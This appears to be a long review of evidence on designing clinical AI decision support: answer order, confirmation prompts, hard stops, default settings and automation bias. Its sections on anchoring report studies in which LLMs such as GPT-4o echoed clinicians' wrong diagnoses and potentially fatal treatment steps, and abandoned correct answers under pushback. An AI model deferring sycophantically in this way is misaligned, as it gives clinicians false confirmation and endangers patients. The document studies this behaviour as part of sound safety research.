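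The strongest support for asking physicians first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment in which physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses. Those who saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those with no AI were the least. The physicians who made a diagnosis first also worked through the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasons and were better at telling right advice from wrong. The AI gave the veterinary radiologists only percentages and flags, without reasons, which may be why so few of them changed their answers.

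The difficulty of the case may matter too. *The Devil's Advocate* tested both orders with 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors), who diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Answering first improved performance in moderately difficult cases but could worsen it in difficult ones. The researchers attribute this to professional identity, because an AI that contradicts a recorded judgement can feel like a challenge to the doctor's authority, particularly to senior doctors. Showing the AI's answer at once provoked less resistance but risked automation bias in simpler tasks. If this pattern holds elsewhere, asking for the physician's judgement first works least well in difficult cases, where a second opinion could help most.

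### The 2026 trial with an LLM

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons to use an LLM. It compared the two orders among 70 US physicians (39 residents and 31 fully trained), almost all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner.

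In the physician-first group, 43 physicians wrote down their diagnoses, the evidence and their next steps, using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system. It produced its own analysis, followed by a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses, with a critique of each. The physicians then had to revise or confirm their answers. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the vignette and saw the AI's analysis before writing anything. Both groups could discuss the case with the AI before submitting.

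Two physicians graded each case without knowing which group it came from. Scores averaged 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the physician-first group. Before seeing the AI's answers, the physician-first group had averaged 75% using ordinary references alone. The trial had no separate group without AI, so some of the physician-first group's improvement could have come from taking a second look at the case.

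After statistical adjustment, the AI-first group scored 3.0 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), which was not a significant difference. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it can't rule out a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). That comparison treated every case as independent, although each physician contributed several, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

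The paper gives two scores for the AI working alone, 90% in its summary and 87% in its results. The 87% is the average, and the 90% appears to be the median, or middle score, of 89.5% rounded up. The physicians' scores of 85% and 82% are averages, so 87% is the fairer comparison. Using it reduces the AI's lead over the AI-first group from five points to two. That lead is based on only 30 of the AI's answers, five for each vignette, and the researchers found no significant difference between the AI alone and physicians using it.

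The AI-first group averaged 631 seconds per case and the physician-first group 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the physician-first group did not always follow the instructions, for instance pasting in the vignette without their own answers. Excluding these six raised the physician-first average to 723 seconds and made the 92-second difference statistically significant.

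The trial did not test whether answering first helps physicians catch wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers. Since the AI scored 87% alone, anchoring on its answers could raise physicians' scores, which might explain the AI-first group's better diagnoses. One physician did notice that the AI had wrongly reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual cut-off of 100.4 °F. A trial with planted errors in both the AI-first and answer-first groups would show how often physicians catch them and whether the order matters.

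### When the AI sees the physician's answer

The physician-first group may also have received worse advice. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in the text it received. They later sampled 29 cases from each group, all from two of the vignettes, and compared the AI's answers with those that physicians had written unaided. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. The next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

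Anchoring can therefore work in either direction. A physician who reads the AI's answer first may move towards it, and an LLM given the physician's answer first may produce a list that resembles it. The second effect is harder to notice because the AI's list looks like independent confirmation. In the example with 1,000 cases, an AI that copied the physician's answers would turn many of the 180 useful corrections into false agreement. The trial compared AI-first order with a flawed version of physician-first order, so the 8.9-point difference could come from the contaminated second opinions rather than from the order itself.

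Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published case records and 21 configurations of eight models. Each configuration analysed each case once without clinician input and once with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps. The instructions asked for an independent analysis both times. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the AI's list was on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to contain it. The fall was largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points, while two configurations of Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant change. A hospital therefore has to test the model it uses.

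When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the AI's list became more likely to include it, by 20.4 points on average. Some of this increase was probably copying, which adds little for a physician who already has the right answer. Copying does more harm when it concerns treatment. Clinicians had rated some of the misleading next steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%.

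Discussing the case with the AI afterwards can create the same problem. When the researchers argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering did so only 6–7% of the time, but when their own first diagnosis was wrong, they accepted a correct argument only about 27% of the time. The AI's agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the physician was right, and its continued disagreement may not be much better evidence that the physician was wrong.

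### Whether physicians revise a recorded answer

A physician who has written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to drop it. The veterinary radiologists rarely dropped theirs, but physicians in other studies were more willing to. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest discomfort and answered four multiple-choice questions. After recording each answer, they either read a prepared response from GPT-4 or asked it their own questions, and could then change the answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% in the half who saw a white man as the patient, and from 63% to 80% in the half who saw a Black woman.

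All the physicians saw AI advice, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look at the case. It also used only one patient. The AI received a written description of the electrocardiogram that named a subtle abnormality, whereas the physicians had to find it in the image. Still, both groups gained about 18 points, which shows that recording an answer doesn't prevent physicians from changing it.

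Many of the improvements came from the first question, where only 12% initially chose the right answer, to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When Goh and colleagues tried the same case on ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test too. If physicians had seen that recommendation, it would have matched most of their initial answers, and answering first would not have alerted them to the mistake.

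Revisions can also make an answer worse. In the physician-first group of the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12 after the physician saw the AI's analysis. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists who made their own diagnoses before reviewing an AI's sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

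*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* tracked such changes among ten radiology residents over 2,230 mammogram readings. The residents first assigned each breast a BI-RADS category without AI. Four weeks later, they saw their category again alongside the AI's output and changed it in 216 readings. Of these changes, 131 moved closer to the judgement of two experts and 80 moved further away. The residents became more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57, although their exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. No group read the mammograms twice without AI, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

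These residents also changed 79 categories when the AI found nothing, making 67 of them less suspicious. A physician who examines the whole case before seeing the AI's output has a chance to avoid an omission error by recording a problem that the AI will miss. Answering first should preserve some of the accuracy that readers in the British mammography study lost on unmarked cancers, provided the physician doesn't later delete a correct finding because the AI did not mark it.

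### Building the order well

Before the physician records a judgement, the software should show everything except the AI's suggestion, including the images, laboratory results and clinical history. It also has to hide indirect signs of that suggestion. If the AI has moved a scan to the top of the worklist or filled in part of the report, the physician already knows roughly what it found.

The physician's answer should be short. A leading diagnosis, one serious alternative and the next step are enough to reveal most of the important disagreements, and take much less time than the full list of evidence in the trial by Everett and colleagues. A confidence rating is also worth asking for, because it could help identify the physicians and cases most open to influence, whether good or bad. The radiology residents later changed their category in 27% of readings when they had rated their confidence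 at 2 out of 5, compared with 3.6% when they had rated it at 5.

The AI should analyse the case without receiving the physician's answer. Telling it to ignore that answer isn't enough, as the 48% overlap shows. The software should send the AI only the patient's information, save its response, and compare the two answers afterwards. For LLMs that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which the clinician obtains the AI's list before sharing any reasoning with it. The physician can still answer first if the AI's list stays hidden until then. Notes in the patient's record, such as "likely pneumonia", can also reveal the physician's opinion and may influence the AI in the same way, so designers should check whether its answers change when they remove such notes.

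Next, the software should show where the physician's and the AI's answers differ, with the evidence for each. An ordinary program can set the answers side by side more reliably than an LLM can. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI left out the comparison in 10% of the physician-first cases. The physician should then actively choose whether to keep or change their answer, and changing it should be as easy as keeping it. Requiring extra typing for every change will discourage physicians from accepting good advice.

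If physicians then discuss the case with the AI, they can make it less likely to copy them by expressing doubt. Lopez and colleagues placed a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's misleading answer. On three models, this restored most or all of the accuracy lost because of that answer, without reducing the benefit of good reasoning. It was less reliable at stopping GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

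The software should save the physician's answers from before and after seeing the AI's, along with the AI's own answer, to show who was right when the physician and the AI disagreed. These records can also matter in court, since mock jurors have taken account of whether a radiologist read a scan both without and with AI. Patients may also prefer that the physician judge first. In one of the vignette experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician formed an independent assessment before looking at the AI's.

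### When it costs more than it saves

The clearest drawback of asking first is the added time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first averaged 57 seconds more per case. If the order caused this difference, a physician who consults an AI 20 times a day would spend 19 more minutes a day. Among physicians who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds per case, which would add 31 minutes a day. The added time depends on the task, however. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order, probably because they had to examine the image anyway. Answering first should therefore add the least time where physicians already form an opinion before looking at the AI's, as in reading a scan, and the most where they would otherwise leave the work to the AI, such as searching a long record for drug interactions.

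A hospital can also lose accuracy if the AI is much better than its physicians and they rarely change their answers. In the example with 1,000 cases, physicians who changed their answer in only 5% of disagreements, whichever side was right, would get about 805 cases right, compared with 900 for the AI alone. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment already gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and a rule that strengthens their first impression could lead them to give those predictions even less.

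These drawbacks are a reason to ask for the physician's judgement first only in selected cases. Buçinca and colleagues propose reserving forcing designs for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For a hospital, these might be cases where a wrong diagnosis would do serious harm, the AI has a weak record, and physicians working alone are reasonably accurate. The software could also ask for a first answer in a random sample of other cases, to check whether physicians still disagree with the AI when they haven't seen its suggestion. It should not delay a warning about immediate danger, such as a severe drug allergy, to get the physician's diagnosis first.

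## Required confirmations, written reasons, delays and hard stops

Software can also require the physician to tick a box, type a reason, wait, or make a phone call after the AI's advice appears and before the order goes through. Designers hope the step will make the physician think, but a busy physician can usually get past it without thinking about the patient.

| Required step | What the physician must do | Intended effect | How to get past it without thinking |
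|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Click "I have checked this" | Compare the advice with the case | Click from habit |
| Written reason | Type a reason or pick one from a list | Look for evidence | Type "clinically indicated", paste the AI's explanation, or pick the top item |
| Enforced wait | Wait a set number of seconds | Use the time to look again | Look at another screen |
| Hard stop | Meet a condition, such as calling a pharmacist | Reconsider, or talk to someone | Find another route, or drop an order the patient needs |

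Most of the evidence comes from hospital drug alerts that don't use AI. These alerts warn physicians about problems with their orders, and researchers count an alert as successful when the physician heeds it. A nudge to verify AI advice has to make physicians more willing to overrule the computer when it is wrong, so a design that works for drug alerts won't necessarily work here.

The difference also affects who should have to give a reason. Physicians who override a drug alert are typically asked for one. If a diagnostic AI worked the same way, physicians could accept its advice with one click but would have to write a sentence to reject it, which would probably make automation bias worse.

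### A block that worked and was withdrawn

A trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007 tested an alert that was close to a hard stop, in ordinary prescribing software. The alert concerned the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reports that researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to receive either the alert or the usual phone call from a pharmacist warning about the combination.

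When a clinician in the alert group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, a pop-up blocked the order with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The clinician could bypass the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exemption only seven times.

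After 57% of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the same was true for 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared. The ten-minute limit probably made the alert look more effective than it was, since a pharmacist's call could easily come later than that, but the effect was still large.

The block also delayed or prevented treatment that patients needed. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who should have received it preventively did not. Two others had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three days. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The hospitals' research ethics board still ended the trial early, although it had at first questioned whether withholding such an obviously useful alert from the control group was ethical.

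The alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a treatment delayed or missed. The researchers did not review how many bleeds the alert had prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. A block on AI advice would carry the same risk of delayed or missed treatment. If a hospital held every antibiotic suggested by an AI until a second doctor confirmed it, patients with sepsis would wait even when the suggestion was right.

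### Written reasons

The same research group tried a weaker requirement, again without AI, for orders combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a commercial alert that needed no response or a customised alert that required one. According to the trial's registry entry, the University of Pennsylvania's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the researchers expected prescribers to order the combination less often if they had to pause and enter a specific reason for overriding the alert.

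Clinicians dropped the drug after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of those that didn't. The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). These results give no evidence that requiring a response helped, though a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

Asking for typed reasons did work in a trial on antibiotics. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) asked some clinicians to type a justification into the patient's record when they prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that antibiotics don't treat. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the rate of such prescriptions fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in this group and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control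 group.

The effect of the justification was therefore about 7 percentage points. A hospital that tried it without a control group would have put the effect at 18 points. The family doctors' organisation AAFP attributes the fall among the controls to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is observing them. Emails comparing each clinician with the best performers reduced prescribing by 5.2 points relative to the control group, without adding a required step to visits. Software that only suggested alternatives to antibiotics had no significant effect.

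At least two differences could explain why typing a reason helped in one trial but not in the other. Colleagues could read the antibiotic justification in the patient's record, but perhaps no one read the reasons entered into the drug alert. Also, there is rarely a good reason to give antibiotics for a cold, so clinicians who try to write one may realize they don't have one, whereas those who combine warfarin with a painkiller often have a reason ready, good or bad.

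Accepting AI advice resembles the painkiller case. An LLM gives a fluent reason with almost every suggestion, so a physician asked "Why do you agree?" can paste it in. Asking which finding in the chart fits the suggestion least well would make copying an answer harder and lead the physician to check the chart, but no trial has tested this on physicians.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many of little use, is the main reason to use required steps sparingly. In the painkiller trial, clinicians went ahead after about three-quarters of the alerts, whether or not they had to respond.

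An override isn't always a mistake. *A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-Demand vs. Computer-Triggered Drug Decision* (2008) tested ordinary prescribing software in primary care. In 75.8% of 585 ignored alerts, doctors thought that the benefit outweighed the risk, already knew about the interaction, or considered it clinically unimportant. Doctors in another group, who saw alerts only when they asked the software for a check, ignored ten, presumably because they seldom asked. Neither version reduced prescribing problems overall.

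The evidence that people override more alerts as they see more of them is weaker than the term "fatigue" suggests. In the near-hard-stop trial, clinicians complied most in the first three months and steadily less after that, though still more than the control group. But the 194 alerts were spread across 55 clinicians, an average of three or four each, which is hardly enough to cause fatigue. The clinicians may have been tired of alerts in general, or they may have told each other how to bypass this one.

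Hospitals take the problem seriously enough to switch some alerts off. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes pop-ups at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, that warned when a patient's genes made a painkiller risky. In April 2023, Sanford turned them off in surgical areas, where orders for these painkillers last only a short time.

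### Three years of an AI that checks the clinician

The best field evidence on required acknowledgements in an LLM tool comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. In its tool, AI Consult, the clinician writes the notes, diagnosis and treatment plan, and OpenAI's GPT-4o checks them, which reverses the usual roles. The users are clinical officers, not physicians. They have three years of academic training and a year's internship, and they see patients on their own.

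The version that Penda introduced in early 2024 ran only when a clinician pressed a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically whenever the clinician finished a part of the record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem. For a moderate concern it shows a yellow bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. For a serious concern it shows a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, though the clinician does not have to change anything.

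Whether clinicians could work with the tool depended on small details. In an early test, acknowledging one red alert counted as leaving a field, which set off another check and sometimes another red alert. The first design had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. When Penda tried running the checks only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward changing it.

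From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the software recorded the alerts without displaying them, so comparing the groups shows the effect of the compulsory click. At first it made very little difference, with 35–40% of visits in both groups ending with a red alert unresolved.

Part of the problem was that the software was slow and alerts arrived too late to be useful. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds. It also began coaching clinicians and discussing real cases in which an alert had improved care. It appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. That share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. Penda made these changes at about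 the same time, so we can't tell from the study which of them mattered.

The clinicians who were already best at resolving red alerts went from leaving 20% unresolved to leaving none, while the worst slipped back towards the end of the coaching period. Korom and colleagues suspect that the latter had generally disengaged. If so, another required click is unlikely to help the clinicians who most need it.

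Independent physicians rated a random sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had seen the alerts. During the coaching period, clinicians with visible alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues. The first month's reductions, 6% and 4%, were not statistically significant. Clinicians also triggered fewer red alerts over time, from 45% of visits at the start to 35% by the end, which suggests that they had learned what the tool looked for. They may have partly learned how to write the notes, since the AI and the raters both judged the written record. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

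The colours were a useful but rough guide. This table shows how often the raters found an error for each colour that remained at the end of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The raters found more than half the diagnoses left in red acceptable, and a fifth of those marked green unacceptable. For the choice of tests, the colour was unrelated to whether the raters found the choice acceptable, so a compulsory pop-up based on it would have interrupted clinicians at random.

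#### The randomised trial

A larger trial followed between April and July 2025, without incentives or enforcement. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favoured the tool but was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. An expert panel judged that clinicians with the tool wrote better treatment plans.

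The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included every case in which the advice was followed fully or not at all, at least 289 of the 573 partial responses must have been unjustified. A common failure was therefore to read the alert and follow only part of its advice, which an acknowledgement button cannot detect.

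Michigan Public (2026) gives an example of the tool at its best. A clinical officer in Nairobi heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credited the AI's double-checking and said she would have missed the defect on any other day.

#### When the alert is wrong

Penda's coaching rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts, which usually means doing what the AI advises. This is risky if they also follow bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from the 2024 version of the tool. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. The AI made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. Some may have matched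 what the clinician had already written, but the figure suggests that clinicians were no better at rejecting harmful advice than at adopting good advice.

Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the same version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, as in the later review, the chance of finding none in the 99 usable cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or seen different kinds of cases. A hospital that relies on a small internal audit to decide which alerts staff must obey could easily enforce harmful alerts.

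### What the required step should ask

Experiments outside medicine suggest that the content of a required step matters more than the number of steps. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One group answered questions about what the plan took for granted, another answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third answered both sets.

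Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Answering the what-if questions as well brought no further benefit and may have been worse. But participants thought the what-if questions helped more, so a hospital that chose prompts by surveying its doctors might pick the weaker one. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what people liked and what worked in a 2021 experiment.

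A clinical version might ask, "Which fact about this patient must be true for this dose to be safe?" A physician who answers "normal kidney function" then knows which laboratory result to check. It is unknown whether physicians would still answer thoughtfully the two-hundredth time, and writing a short essay differs greatly from treating a patient.

Another way to make people think is to give them a partial explanation that they have to complete themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this on 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This is probably because a full explanation made the answers in these tasks easy to check, while a partial one required more work.

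*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) supports this reading with five studies of 731 people. Over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Designers should therefore try to make the check easier before making physicians work harder.

In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza propose software that presents arguments for two competing diagnoses and requires the clinician to choose one, so nobody can complete the step by clicking "accept". They had no results when they described the design. The obvious weakness is that both diagnoses can be wrong and, as with GPT-4's ranked lists, clinicians may stop looking for others.

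### The cost in time

A required step leaves physicians less time for other work, and hurried physicians may handle wrong advice worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. They did half the images under time pressure. The experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's figure.

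The AI also made up for some of the accuracy lost to time pressure, so hurried experts had some reason to rely on it. Still, a prompt that leaves a physician 20 minutes behind schedule could harm decisions in later cases that have no prompt.

Penda's clinics record over 1,000 visits and over 8,000 AI checks a day, or about eight checks per visit. If a clinician saw 20 patients a day and the AI made a suggestion at every check, the clinician would receive 160 suggestions a day, each of which could trigger a prompt. The seconds per prompt below are assumptions.

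| Required step | Time per prompt | Prompt on all 160 | Prompt on the riskiest 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to acknowledge | 5 seconds | 13 minutes | 1 minute |
| Read and confirm | 15 seconds | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Type a reason or wait | 30 seconds | 80 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Check the chart properly | 60 seconds | 160 minutes | 16 minutes |

The median visit in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, so a 30-second step on every suggestion would take as much time as seven visits. A one-minute check on the riskiest tenth of suggestions would take about as much time in total as a five-second click on every suggestion, but people learn to click without reading.

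The comparison also depends on how well the software picks the riskiest tenth. Suppose eight of the 160 suggestions are wrong and four of them are among the 16 the software flags. The selective prompt then misses half the errors, so it catches more overall only if physicians are more than twice as likely to spot a wrong suggestion with 16 prompts a day as with 160. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. If the software picks cases no better than chance, the selective prompt saves time but catches very few errors.

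### When a required step is justified

A hospital should require a step only where the physician can do something useful at that moment. The relevant result should be on the screen or one click away, and the prompt should appear before the physician has told the patient the plan. If checking a suggestion would take ten minutes that the physician doesn't have, the physician will tick the box without checking, and the record will show a check that didn't happen.

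The error also has to be serious enough to justify the interruptions. For low-risk suggestions, the hospital should rely on a signal that physicians can ignore, as Penda did with its yellow bell. It should lower the threshold for compulsory prompts only if physicians are still acting on the ones they already see.

Software that prompts physicians for a reason should do so when they accept risky advice as well as when they reject it. The reason should include a fact about the patient, and a colleague should read at least some of the answers. If physicians choose reasons from a menu that includes "other", they will mostly select that option.

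An enforced delay is the hardest of the four to justify. Physicians who have already checked the advice must wait as long as those who haven't, and no hospital trial supports using one. If a delay seems necessary, the physician should be able to end it by opening the relevant result.

A hard stop is justified only for orders that are nearly always wrong. Suppose it catches every wrong order and delays every right one. If nine in ten of the blocked orders are wrong, the block does more good than harm unless delaying a right order is over nine times as harmful as carrying out a wrong one. If only one in ten is wrong, which would be a fairly poor record for an AI, the block does more good than harm only if carrying out a wrong order is more than nine times as harmful as delaying a right one. Few diagnoses or treatment suggestions will meet this standard, but a tenfold overdose or a drug the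 patient is severely allergic to might.

Physicians need a fast way to override a hard stop at any hour. The Philadelphia alert allowed an exception when the antibiotic was urgently needed but not when warfarin was, and two of the four patients with delayed or missed treatment were waiting for warfarin. A safer hard stop would let a physician declare an emergency for either drug, release the order at once and have a pharmacist review it afterwards.

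## Default settings: pre-filled answers, saved records and blame

A required step adds work to every case it covers, but changing a default adds hardly any, because a default only applies when the physician leaves it unchanged. An AI tool has many default settings, and most of them favour either accepting the advice or checking it, even if nobody chose them for that reason.

| Setting | Favours accepting | Favours checking |
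|---|---|---|
| Advice | Appears at once | Stays hidden until the physician asks |
| Text field | Contains the AI's text | Starts blank |
| Buttons | "Accept" already selected | Nothing selected |
| Rejecting the advice | Physician must type a replacement | One click, the same as accepting |
| No response | The AI's answer stands | The case stays open |
| Saved record | Shows that the physician overruled the AI | Shows only the physician's answer |

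The settings on the right have drawbacks. Blank fields take time to fill, and clinicians at Penda Health used their AI in only about 60% of visits when they had to press a button to get it. The last row is based on one small pilot study, and a hospital that follows it loses information it may need later.

Defaults influence people for several reasons. Changing one takes effort, even if only a click. A physician may also read it as the hospital's recommendation. And people tend to leave things as they are, especially when they have no strong view. The remedy depends on the reason. If effort is the problem, rejecting the AI's suggestion should take no more work than accepting it. If physicians mistake a pre-filled answer for the hospital's recommendation, the screen can display a notice that nobody has checked it. If they tend to leave things as they are, a blank field forces them to choose.

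### Defaults in ordinary prescribing software

One of the strongest results comes from software without AI. Patel, Day and colleagues (2016) studied a change at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics in *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System-Wide Redesign of Default Options*. The software began switching every prescription to a generic equivalent, if one existed, unless the physician ticked a box labelled "dispense as written". Penn Medicine reports that the share of generic prescriptions rose immediately from 75% to 98%. The effect was still there two and a half years later.

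Ticking a box takes about a second, so effort alone can hardly explain a 23-point rise. Most physicians probably didn't mind which version the patient got and left the default in place.

An earlier design with the same aim had a much smaller effect. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, describes a 2015 study by Patel and others of 255 physicians. When physicians in some clinics searched for a brand-name drug, the results listed only generic equivalents. Compared with control clinics, generic prescribing rose by 10.5 percentage points for beta blockers, 4 for statins and 2.1 for a group of stomach drugs, though the last increase could be due to chance. The two studies covered different drugs, so they are only roughly comparable, but the smaller increases suggest that not every default will produce a 23-point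 change.

The effects of defaults have varied widely at other hospitals. In one study in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a new default raised the share of transfusion patients whose doctors ordered a follow-up platelet count from 7% to 59.4%. The share fell back to 7.5% when the researchers reversed the default, which is good evidence that the default caused the change. In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, a 90-day default raised the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days from 70.7% to 91.7%. But *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, a randomised trial at 36 sites, found that a default of ten tablets raised the share of prescriptions for ten or fewer by only 7.6 percentage points.

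One plausible explanation is that physicians have firmer opinions about how many painkillers a patient needs than about whether a statin prescription should last 30 or 90 days. If so, a pre-filled AI diagnosis will have little effect on physicians who are sure of a different diagnosis and a large effect on those who are undecided. Undecided physicians may well benefit from a good suggestion, but they are also the least able to spot a bad one.

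### When rejecting the advice takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that extra effort discouraged people from correcting wrong suggestions and had other effects too. Its 2,784 participants were online workers, who did not need medical training. Each person saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly read from the table but the researchers had actually prepared. Everyone had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, but only half also had to enter the right figure when they chose "incorrect".

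The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. People who had to type a replacement accepted more of the wrong figures, as the Safety Report says, but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the requirement made no difference to accuracy in an analysis that adjusted for participants' backgrounds and attitudes.

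Extra effort made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy did not fall even though more than half the scored figures were wrong, so the same change in behaviour would probably raise accuracy in a clinic where most suggestions are right.

This result weakens the case for making rejection easy, since a hospital whose AI is much better than its physicians might gain from making rejection tedious. But the wrong advice that gets through may be the most harmful, and a tedious process doesn't help physicians tell wrong advice from right. A hospital that wants its physicians to trust the AI more could instead show them the AI's track record, and they could still reject a dangerous suggestion quickly.

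The kind of error mattered much more than the typing. Participants could check some errors against the table, and of these they caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules of the task. A clinical tool can make more of its errors checkable by showing the source of each statement by default.

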